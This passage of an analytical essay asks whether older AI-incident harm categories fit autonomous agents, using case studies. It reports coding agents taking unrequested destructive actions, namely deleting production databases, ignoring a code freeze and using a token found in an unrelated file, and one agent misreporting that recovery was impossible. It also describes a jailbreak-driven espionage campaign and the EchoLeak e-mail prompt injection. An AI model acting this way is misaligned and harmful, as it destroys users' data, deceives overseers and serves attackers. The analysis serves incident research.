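# Whether harm categories drawn from earlier AI incidents fit autonomous agents

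## The six older categories and the test put to them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm or, under some definitions, in a near miss. Researchers and volunteers collect public reports of these events and sort them by cause: a user abused the system, somebody attacked it, it made an error, or the people in charge of it failed to step in. Sorting by cause is meant to help prevent further incidents, since each cause calls for action from a different party. Most of the systems in these collections ranked, scored, recommended or generated something, and a person then decided what to do with the result. AI agents instead carry out multi-step tasks through software tools, and some pass part of the work to other agents. It is unclear whether the causes found in older incidents will still separate the newer ones, and the answer depends largely on the assumptions behind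 the categories.

### Incidents, databases and taxonomies

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit project that went online in November 2020. Anyone may submit a news article, court filing or other public document, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or a known one. Ten articles about one crash count as ten reports of one incident. In the talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, the project's executive director, McGregor (2026), said the database held 6,173 reports in May 2026. McGregor also said the project chose the word "incident" because "accident" and "failure" exclude intentional harm, and a "vulnerability" or "hazard" is not an event.

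By the end of July 2026, the database's incident numbers had reached 1618. In *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), its editor grouped 11 of the 148 newest entries under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Atherton warns against reading such counts as frequencies, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research that season.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current editorial rules. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. Editors apply a but-for test, asking whether the particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. Near harm counts if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously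 until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. An error confined to testing usually does not qualify either.

Other bodies define "incident" differently. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves the word for actual harm, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

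In this field, a taxonomy is a set of questions and categories that annotators fill in for each incident. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three: one on kinds of harm, one on technical causes, and one from MIT whose causal part covers entity, intent and timing. Kinds of harm are easy to confuse with mechanisms of harm. Financial loss, for example, is a kind of harm that can result from a cloned voice on the telephone, a miscalculated benefit or a rigged search ranking. Those are three different mechanisms, and different people could stop each one.

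### What makes a system an agent

Definitions of agents are no more settled. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) organises a growing collection of criteria around environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed a rule strict enough to decide which products to catalogue, and they required four properties together:

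- autonomy, meaning that the system can do most of a task by itself, though it may still need its user for critical decisions;
- goal complexity, which in practice meant at least three tool calls in a row from a high-level request, without step-by-step instructions;
- interaction with an environment, which meant write access to a computer and a choice of tools;
- generality, or the ability to cope with vague instructions and new tasks.

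Definitions of an AI agent share a common core that is enough for sorting incidents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions through tools, with some independence from its user. A sub-agent is an agent that receives part of a task from another agent. Atherton and McGregor caution editors to look at what the system did and ignore the word "agentic" in its marketing. In their scheme, tool access alone does not make a system an agent. The evidence has to show that the system carried out consequential actions over several steps, such as deleting files, changing an account or moving money.

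Staufer and colleagues also state the difference that matters most for causes of harm, which is that an agent can take a harmful action itself. A chatbot often does harm when a person acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code that it wrote.

### Hoffmann's six mechanisms

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has worked with the database for years. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), its fullest account of causes, lists six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional.

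Harm by design comes from a system that its developer built for a harmful purpose. Examples include weapons that use AI for targeting and apps that turn photographs into fake nudes. In a less obvious case, the South Korean internet portal Naver allegedly adjusted its shopping search to rank its own services above competitors'.

In misuse, only the user intends harm. In 2023, members of the forum 4chan took a voice synthesis model that the company ElevenLabs had built for other purposes and used it to make celebrities appear to say hateful and violent things.

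The third intentional mechanism is an attack on the AI system, in which someone compromises or manipulates it against the wishes of its developer and deployer (the organisation that puts it to use). Most attacks in the database took place in experiments and harmed no one. The harmful ones were often jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Shortly after ChatGPT's release, users jailbroke it to obtain violent content and instructions for crimes. Hoffmann calls these prompts "prompt injection". For agents, the term refers more narrowly to instructions placed in material the system reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, so that it acts on them as if they came from its principal (the person or organisation whose instructions it is supposed to follow).

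The AI failure category covers errors, malfunctions, loss of performance and bias. Arkansas, for example, used an algorithm to set home care hours for people with disabilities, and many lost hours although their health had not changed. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

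Failures of human oversight happen when supervisors do not notice or correct what a system does. The testing organisation ETS ran voice recognition software on recordings of an English test for UK visas, to catch people who sat the test for someone else. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a test invalid, and they still agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The UK government cancelled visas and began deportations because of the results.

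Integration harm can occur even when a system works as intended and nobody means to hurt anyone. Starbucks introduced a scheduling algorithm that matched staff to predicted store traffic. It saved money, as the company wanted, but workers' shifts changed constantly and at short notice, and their weekly hours varied widely.

### Where the categories come from

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) set out CSET's framework for recognising AI harm. Annotators then applied it to more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database; *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the number as 214. According to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators classified each incident independently, and reviewers checked their work. For each incident, the annotators had to trace what CSET calls the chain of harm,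 the series of events between the use of the system and the damage. The six mechanisms are patterns that Hoffmann saw recurring in those chains, rather than categories derived from a theory of causes.

Those incidents were not a random sample, and the database had grown by more than half since the work began. Hoffmann therefore validated the six categories by sorting a random sample of 200 incidents into them. AI failure played a part in 89, far more than any other mechanism. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built one for the purpose, because outsiders rarely know which model produced a fake video or a piece of malware. The totals do not add up to 200 because one incident could receive several categories (multi-label coding).

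The exercise is good evidence that the categories cover the older incidents, but weaker evidence that other people would sort those incidents the same way. Hoffmann both devised the categories and did the analysis, and reports no measure of agreement with a second coder.

### The sorting rule as a decision tree

Hoffmann gives definitions and examples, not a procedure, but the definitions fit together as a short series of questions.

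1. Did a person intend harm? If so, go to question 2. If not, or if there is no evidence either way, go to question 3.
2. Who was it?
   - The developer, usually with the user's agreement: harm by design.
   - The user, against the developer's intentions: misuse.
   - An outsider who compromised or manipulated the system: attack on an AI system.
3. If nobody intended harm, what went wrong?
   - The system made an error, malfunctioned, lost performance or gave biased output: AI failure.
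   - The people supervising it did not notice or correct its behaviour: failure of human oversight.
   - The system worked as intended but did not suit its setting: integration harm.

The visa case shows why a coder has to check each part of question 3 separately. No one set out to harm the test-takers, which leads to that question. Software that finds fraud in 97% of recordings has almost certainly erred, so the answer to the first part is yes. The reviewers also failed, so the answer to the second part is yes too. A coder who stopped at the first yes would call this an AI failure and never consider the reviewers. Few cases would reach the human oversight check under that rule, because supervisors mostly fail by letting an error through.

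Question 2 has a similar weakness. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for a crime is its user, which suggests misuse, but has also defeated its safeguards, which suggests an attack. McGregor makes the point more generally, writing that misuse "maps to security in the presence of guardrails". If a model's operator has forbidden a request and a user gets an answer anyway, the event is also a security incident.

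### Four assumptions under the tree

The questions depend on certain assumptions about the incident. Those assumptions held often enough in the older data that Hoffmann did not need to argue for them.

The first assumption is that intent belongs to a person. Harm by design, misuse and attack differ in who intended the harm, but in each case it is a person or an organisation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), however, defines a user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI", and observes that in systems of several agents the users are commonly other agents. Suppose an agent tells a sub-agent to do something harmful that no person asked for. The answer to question 1 is then no, although the sub-agent did exactly what its user requested. One could say that the first agent intended the harm, but Staufer and colleagues, for example, use words like "pursue" and "choose" only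 as shorthand for computation and make no claim about human-like intentions.

The tree also refers to "the system", as if only one system had acted. CSET's annotators recorded whether several AI systems were interacting, but this was supplementary information and did not affect the assessment of harm. Many of Hoffmann's examples are single-purpose tools, such as an algorithm for care hours, one for shifts or one for voices. A coder classifying an incident that involves a planner, two sub-agents and a monitoring model must first decide which of them "erred".

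A third assumption is that the system's behaviour links directly to the harm. Hoffmann and Frase require a clear chain of events, and harm that would not have occurred without the system's behaviour. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as an AI harm, even though AI ran the train. They do count the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, who was hit by a self-driving Uber after its model had struggled to recognise a jaywalker as a pedestrian. Paeth and colleagues point out that the test is counterfactual, and that it is sometimes impossible to establish what would have happened otherwise, even for simpler systems. Both crashes involved short chains of events. When a chain contains several hundred actions, most of them harmless in isolation, the coder has many more counterfactual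 questions to answer.

Last, the category of oversight failure assumes that a person could have reviewed the behaviour. ETS had two such people for each test. CSET's annotators already distinguished systems that suggest decisions to a person, systems that act while a person watches and can override them, and systems that operate with no simultaneous human oversight. For the third kind, "the supervisors failed to notice" can only mean that somebody earlier decided to do without supervisors or that somebody later failed to read the logs, which are different mistakes, often made by different people.

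### What the older data already could not separate

Hoffmann concedes that several mechanisms can operate at once. Attackers often break a system in order to misuse it, performance problems and lapses of oversight occur together, and a system built to do harm can malfunction and do more harm than its makers wanted. The categories already overlapped before agents, so an agent incident that fits two of them does not refute the scheme.

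Intent is also "a spectrum", in Hoffmann's words. Some developers mean to cause harm and some are surprised by it, but others neglect to consider the consequences, or foresee them and go ahead. The last two cases are hard to classify as either harm by design or integration harm, and settling them would require knowing the company's internal deliberations. Hoffmann treats edge cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This rule is sensible, but it contributes, to an unknown extent, to the finding that most incidents were unintentional.

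Earlier coders had the same difficulty. CSET's first taxonomy, from 2021, covered 100 incidents. The AI Incident Database lists 72 of them as probable accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear, so intent was unclear in nearly a quarter of cases before agents were an issue. The 48 undecidable incidents in Hoffmann's later sample are also about a quarter of the total, but there the doubt is about who meant harm rather than whether anyone did.

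Because the database depends on journalism, it overrepresents events that attract attention and probably underrepresents integration harm. It also misses harm that builds up without a distinct event, such as the effect of heavy reliance on AI in education.

The older data also included systems that took actions. Hoffmann cites crashes with driver-assistance technology twice, once as AI failures and once as failures of human oversight. These cars steered and braked while the driver was supposed to watch, a task that people do badly over long periods. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, found many crashes in which the car returned control less than one second before impact, leaving the driver almost no time to intervene. The regulator traced part of the problem to the manufacturers' design choices, so the developer may be best placed to prevent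 an oversight failure.

The crashes are the older incidents most similar to agent incidents, and they show that not everything about agents is new. But a car on a motorway has few possible actions and does not hand part of the drive to another system, and the decisive behaviour usually occurs within seconds of the collision.

### Four criteria of transfer

A set of categories transfers from the older incidents to agents if it still does its work there. Four criteria make that testable.

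The first requirement is coverage, which means that every incident should fit a category. A catch-all category would meet this requirement trivially, as would giving each incident every label, so the category must also describe how the harm came about.

The second criterion is agreement. Independent coders with the same record should reach the same label. The usual measure is kappa, which corrects for luck:

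κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two coders who agree on 80% of cases, where chance alone would produce 50%, have a kappa of 0.6. Perfect agreement is not a reasonable demand, since Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but never removed it. Hoffmann and Frase found more disagreement about intangible harm. For example, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, which some would call an inconvenience and others emotional distress.

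Third, the record must contain the facts needed to decide. Two coders can agree that a case is undecidable, as they might well have done with Hoffmann's 48. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that outsiders lack from facts that nobody has any more, for example because the operator kept no adequate logs. With agents, the deciding facts are likely to be the instructions, the permissions, the sequence of actions and any approvals. If records of these exist, companies hold most of them.

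The fourth criterion is prevention, meaning that a category should identify someone who can stop a repeat. Hoffmann keeps misuse and harm by design separate for this reason, even though they are hard to tell apart, because misuse calls for measures aimed at users and harm by design calls for measures aimed at developers. Identifying who can prevent a repeat does not assign fault, since a company can be the only one able to fix a problem even if it was not negligent. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) likewise calls for categories that describe incidents "without blaming implicated parties".

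Meeting some of the criteria can make it harder to meet others. A coder could file every agent incident under AI failure because the agent did something it should not have done. Every incident would then have a category, coders would mostly agree, and the records would need little detail. But the label would cover both incidents where the model misread an instruction and incidents where an operator gave it access to everything, so readers could not tell from the label whether the model or the operator needed to change.

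## Deleted production databases: AI failure or failure of human oversight?

Between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents at three companies reportedly deleted live data or infrastructure without being asked to. Nobody meant harm and no attacker took part, so in Hoffmann's scheme the cause must be unintentional. Both AI failure and failure of human oversight fit, since the agent took a harmful step and nobody stopped it. The people involved disagreed in public about which it was.

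### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app on Replit. There, users describe the software they want in ordinary language, and an AI agent writes and runs it. According to SaaStr, the work took more than 100 hours. By the eighth day he was complaining of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

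Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that a file in the project, replit.md, contained instructions for the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. SaaStr counts eleven further warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only text in the agent's input, and SaaStr writes that Replit's architecture had no way to enforce it.

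The agent's database queries then came back empty. Without asking, the agent ran `npm run db:push`, a command that typically changes a database's structure to match the code. Records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies disappeared. These were live records because Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production (the version real users see). In its account, SaaStr asks "Our fault?" and answers that it never thought the databases would be the same.

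Much of this sequence comes from the agent's own report, which is weak evidence. Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, so the question already contained the answer. The agent agreed, listed the instructions it had broken and said it had run the command in a panic. 80 Level quotes the agent as saying that Lemkin objected immediately, "But it was already too late." A language model can generate a plausible explanation of an error whether or not it matches the computation that produced the error. The agent also did not explain why the queries came back empty.

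In its report, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data anyway. According to SaaStr, the agent gave the wrong answer because it lacked access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

The Stack was less sympathetic to Lemkin. It pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks, including for databases, and that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It also considered "production" too grand a term for a pet project. heise online reports that Lemkin himself called it a demo app, although the deleted data were real.

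Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the platform was at fault. In a post that NDTV reproduces, he wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit started to separate development and production databases automatically. It also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

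### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, failed in one region of mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* puts the outage at about 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing unnamed Amazon employees, attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), which summarises that report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people to push changes, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error.

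Amazon objected in a statement that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argued that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. It added that no customer inquired about the interruption and that a second event the newspaper reported never affected AWS. An Amazon spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* said that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that users configure which actions it may take.

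Amazon's statement is the most direct account of the outage, but it does not describe what Kiro did, and it neither confirms nor denies that the agent deleted an environment. According to the statement, Amazon afterwards introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", which suggests that some production access had not required it before. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, write that Kiro "bypassed" the two-person sign-off. That could mean that the agent defeated a safeguard, but the reported facts fit equally well with a safeguard that did not apply to the engineer's permissions.

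### Cursor and PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes how it lost its database on 24 April 2026:

1. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system.
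2. It ran into a mismatch in login credentials and set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It searched for an API token, a key that lets a program give commands to a service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
4. It sent Railway one deletion command with that token. Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.

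The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to remove the backups too. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and helped the firms reconstruct the rest from payment histories, calendars and e-mails.

Crane published this account while the data still seemed lost. Railway later recovered the database. Giving the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable and that Railway keeps additional disaster backups elsewhere.

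The two accounts also disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane writes that every Railway token has full authority and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to a workspace or a project, but concedes that its interface did not make the right choice obvious. The easiest path produced a token "with more access than the work required".

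Railway kept a volume recoverable for 48 hours if someone deleted it by hand in the dashboard, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published it as a confession. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. But the rule it quoted covers "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent deleted storage through a hosting company's API, which is not a git command. The agent arguably violated the rule's purpose but not its wording, so a coder should not take the confession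 as proof that it disobeyed a clear prohibition. Lemkin's freeze was a much less ambiguous instruction than the git rule.

### Reviewers, drivers and people who set rules beforehand

Hoffmann explains oversight failures largely through two habits of mind. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output as more objective and truthful than it is, and it probably influenced the ETS reviewers in the visa case. Hoffmann adds anchoring, in which people start from the machine's answer and stay close to it. Automation complacency, the term the US road safety regulator uses for drivers of partly automated cars, combines too much trust in a system with the human tendency to stop paying attention when monitoring it.

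The reviewer is "in the loop" because nothing should happen until a person decides, while the driver is "on the loop" because the car acts by itself and the driver is supposed to take over when necessary. Both could prevent the harm, at least in principle, and the two habits explain why people fail to do so.

Lemkin had no such opportunity once the command was running. After setting a rule, the next thing he saw was the result. He had spent days catching the agent's errors and repeating his instructions, so he was not a trusting supervisor. Watching closely would hardly have helped Crane, because a person would have had nine seconds to notice the command, understand it and stop it. Amazon's two-person sign-off resembles the arrangement at ETS, but if the reported account is right, the change never reached two reviewers, so they could not have been biased in its favour.

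Automation bias played a part in the Replit case only after the deletion, when Lemkin at first believed the agent's statement that the data were gone. He told Fortune that with more experience "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged that statement. Doing so would have shortened the recovery but not prevented the deletion.

In all three cases, people misjudged what the agent could access. SaaStr did not know that its test and live data shared a database, and Crane did not know that a token for web domains could delete storage. At Amazon, according to the newspaper, the operator's permissions were broader than expected. These mistakes about configuration were made before the agent did anything, and a person who monitors the agent constantly can still make them.

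### Applying the two labels

The Replit deletion is an AI failure by any ordinary reading, because the agent acted against a written instruction and then gave false information about recovery. The PocketOS deletion is also an AI failure, despite the doubt about the git rule, because the agent destroyed data based on a guess it hadn't checked, during a task that didn't require deleting anything.

The Kiro incident is harder to label. Engineers sometimes delete and rebuild an environment on purpose, which can be a reasonable repair in a test environment. Whether it was an error here depends on what the engineer asked for and what the agent could know about the environment, and neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources have given those details. If the action was reasonable but the setting was wrong, someone classifying the incident could argue that it was an integration harm.

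"Failure of human oversight" fits all three incidents under Hoffmann's shortest definition, harm from "the failure of human-machine-teams". It fits much less well if it means that supervisors did not notice or correct the system's behaviour, because Lemkin noticed and objected, and the other supervisors had little or no time to do so.

Outside commentators were similarly split. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". The Freedom of the Press Foundation traces it partly to a decision to give an agent access to production, although in Crane's account nobody knowingly made that decision. Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, and considers Railway's failures arguably worse because they affect every customer. Railway's users also disagreed. In *Any changes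 to protect database backups from volume delete?*, the customer sungkhum asked whether Railway would change its infrastructure. One person replied that the scope of Railway's tokens was "pretty dangerous". Another thought people would be fine if they did not leave a production key in a random file.

Only Amazon's argument rules AI out altogether. Excessive permissions explain why a deletion could succeed but not why it was attempted, and an engineer with the same permissions might never have tried it. If the newspaper's account is right, the outage required both the agent's action and the permissions, so "user error, not AI" presents two joint causes as alternatives. Amazon also develops Kiro, which gives it a reason to prefer an explanation that leaves the product out. Still, Amazon has a point about prevention, because a control that works only when the agent behaves well is a poor one,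 and peer review would also catch a careless engineer.

### Who has to fix what

According to Hoffmann, performance standards and testing can reduce AI failures but do little about the limits of human oversight. To improve oversight, Hoffmann recommends interfaces that account for people's attention spans and reaction times, and research on reducing cognitive biases.

Calling these incidents AI failures assigns the problem to whoever builds the system, but two companies built each of the systems that SaaStr and PocketOS used. Replit's agent and Cursor were each running a Claude model from Anthropic. Anthropic could train a model to check before it deletes anything, while Replit and Cursor could block the command regardless of what the model produces. Crane insisted on the second kind of protection, writing that instructions in a prompt are "advisory, not enforcing".

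Calling these incidents oversight failures is misleading because it places the problem with the supervisors. Training Lemkin to resist automation bias would not have saved the database, nor would closer attention from Crane. Of the measures the companies took, only Amazon's added a human reviewer, by requiring a second person for production access. Replit separated two databases, and Railway delayed deletions. Both changes limit the damage even if the agent makes the same mistake and nobody is watching.

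### Is this only the old overlap?

A defender of the older categories could reply that none of this is new, since the ETS case already combined bad software with careless reviewers and a coder may assign both labels. The older cases also show that supervisors may be unable to intervene. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, a tool that calculates a patient's risk of opioid misuse. Doctors were formally free to ignore the score, but many states required them to consult the program, and in some states the police could search its data without a warrant. Doctors relied on the scores because they feared losing their licences, so telling them to pay closer attention would not have solved the problem.

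The reply is sound but limited, and the NarxCare case shows that oversight failure never referred only to inattentive people. But in the ETS case the two labels describe separate events: the software made an accusation, and the staff confirmed it. One can examine each event separately, and better reviewers could have prevented the harm even with the same bad software. The doctors using NarxCare also had a decision to make after they saw the score, however much pressure they were under.

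In the database cases, the only human contribution to examine came before the agent's error. A coder who writes "AI failure and failure of human oversight" therefore records that the agent did something wrong and that nobody prevented it, which is true of almost any accident with an agent. The two labels were informative about ETS because they identified two parties who could each have stopped the harm, but for PocketOS they identify neither Railway's token nor its missing delay.

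Crashes of partly automated cars are a closer comparison, because a driver who gets control back just before impact is about as helpless as Crane was. These crashes support keeping a category for the arrangements around a system, but not one whose name singles out the person operating it.

### Splitting oversight into four controls

An obvious remedy is to divide oversight into the controls people can put around an agent. Permissions determine what the agent can reach, and approval determines which actions need a person's consent. Monitoring determines whether someone can see and stop an action in progress, and recovery determines whether anyone can undo it.

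| Control | Replit | Kiro | Cursor and PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Test and live data shared one database | The agent had its operator's access, reportedly wider than expected | A token created for web domains could delete storage |
| Approval | The freeze required consent, but nothing enforced it | Two-person sign-off was normal but reportedly did not stop the change | The API asked for no confirmation |
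| Monitoring | By the agent's report, Lemkin objected too late | Unknown | The deletion took nine seconds |
| Recovery | Rollback worked, although the agent denied it | The service returned after about 13 hours | The API lacked the dashboard's 48-hour undo; Railway later recovered the data |

This is clearly better for prevention, because most of the entries point to something that an identifiable company or user could change. It also shows differences that the single label hides. Wang and colleagues, who sort incidents by how the interaction between people and agents broke down, use Replit as an example of insufficient control, Cursor as an example of no timely intervention and Kiro as an example of authority that extended beyond its original purpose, although their scheme allows one incident to have several of these problems.

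Of the four controls, permissions explain the most here, and monitoring, the closest to the older meaning of oversight, explains the least. A permission is a decision about what an agent may do, made before there is any behaviour to oversee, so calling a bad permission a failure of oversight extends the word to most of the system's design. It is clearer to label the controls separately from the agent's conduct. A coder would then record whether the agent departed from its instructions and which controls allowed its action to cause harm.

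The split does not sort incidents into either AI failures or oversight failures, and for agents of this kind such a choice is probably not possible. Replit and PocketOS would still count as AI failures and would also receive several control labels. A control label can also concern more than one party. The permissions entry for PocketOS concerns both Crane, which left a powerful token in a file, and Railway, which made it easy for users to create such a token without realising how powerful it was.

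Hindsight also complicates coding, because after almost any accident someone can think of a control that would have prevented it. Coders who record every such control will soon give every incident all four labels. They could limit this by marking a control as failed only if somebody had set it up or was relying on it, and as absent if it would have helped but nobody had provided it. Under this rule, they would mark Lemkin's freeze as failed and a confirmation step in Railway's API as absent. The rule is hard to apply to the two-person sign-off in the Kiro case, because Amazon has not said whether the sign-off requirement covered the engineer's role at the time.

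## An espionage campaign and a hijacked assistant: misuse or attack?

Nobody intended harm in the database cases. When someone other than the developer does intend harm, Hoffmann's scheme has two labels, misuse and attack. A 2025 espionage campaign looks like a clear case of misuse, because the people who gave the agent its tasks were the culprits. EchoLeak, a security demonstration from the same year, looks like a clear case of attack, because the user was innocent and the harmful instruction arrived in an e-mail.

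### The campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code, and spent ten days investigating. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

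The group had built a framework that connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools and tracked progress. A person entered a target, and the framework split the operation into small technical jobs for Claude sub-agents, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences.

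Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to get further into a network, and the final selection of data to take. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per target.

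Outside experts disputed how autonomous the espionage campaign was. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, found the 90% figure hard to accept. She describes a hybrid in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, in which people supervised the critical decisions and had to correct Claude's errors, such as made-up credentials. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and NYU, considered the individual attacks trivial but the degree of automatic coordination new.

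Anthropic's own head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, qualified the claim too. He told CyberScoop, in *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. He also estimated that without the AI, the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people.

Others objected that they could not check the account. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations tell whether the same group had attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, wanted to know how often people had to intervene and which tasks AI had actually sped up.

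Anthropic inferred the model's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. These are reasonable grounds for saying that no person typed each command, but they are a poor measure of who contributed what, because approving a break-in takes minutes and building the framework may have taken weeks. The exact percentage hardly matters for classifying the case, though. Anthropic and its critics agree that people picked the victims and authorised the intrusions, so the intent clearly came from people.

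### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that an outsider could make it disclose a company's data by sending one e-mail. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes the sequence:

1. The attacker sends a harmless-looking e-mail that contains hidden instructions for Copilot.
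2. Copilot reads the e-mail and follows the instructions, gathering sensitive information from internal files.
3. The information reaches the attacker, and Copilot conceals where the instructions came from, so the user cannot trace what happened.

The user does not have to click on anything. According to *EchoLeak*, Aim Labs' summary of its own research, the method could extract anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had fetched. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim Labs published in June, once the repair was complete.

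No one is known to have been harmed. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists no exploitation. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* calls the exploit "real-world" because it worked on a product in use. But *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 agent-related events, codes it as a demonstrated capability, not realised harm. It would probably count as a vulnerability, not an incident, under the AI Incident Database's rules.

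Copilot is also a borderline agent. Goldman calls it an agent and writes that it scans e-mails in the background. Kumar and colleagues give it their lowest level of autonomy, "assistant", because the retrieval happened during a user's request. EchoLeak is therefore best treated as a test of which label would have applied if a criminal had used the method before Microsoft fixed it.

### Both cases in the decision tree

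EchoLeak is easy to classify as an attack. The sender of the e-mail intends harm, which leads to question 2, and is an outsider who manipulates the system against the wishes of its developer and deployer. Hoffmann would call it a confidentiality attack, meaning one that extracts sensitive information.

The espionage campaign also leads to question 2, but there it fits all three answers. The operators were users who meant to cause harm, against Anthropic's wishes, so the case is misuse. They also got past Claude's safeguards by lying about their purpose, which Anthropic calls jailbreaking and Hoffmann classifies as an attack. And if "the system" is the group's framework and not Claude, its developers built it to break into other people's networks, which is harm by design. Hoffmann's footnote acknowledges that one party sometimes has several of these roles, but in its example OpenAI both develops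 and deploys ChatGPT while other people use it.

Harm by design is the least useful of the three labels for Claude, because the only developers it identifies are the spies. But it correctly describes the framework, and it matters more as such software becomes available ready-made. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the campaign's methods have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and that publicly available tools reproduce much of the framework. Someone who publishes a tool for autonomous intrusion may be a developer in Hoffmann's sense without ever accessing a victim's network.

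### An old overlap between two definitions

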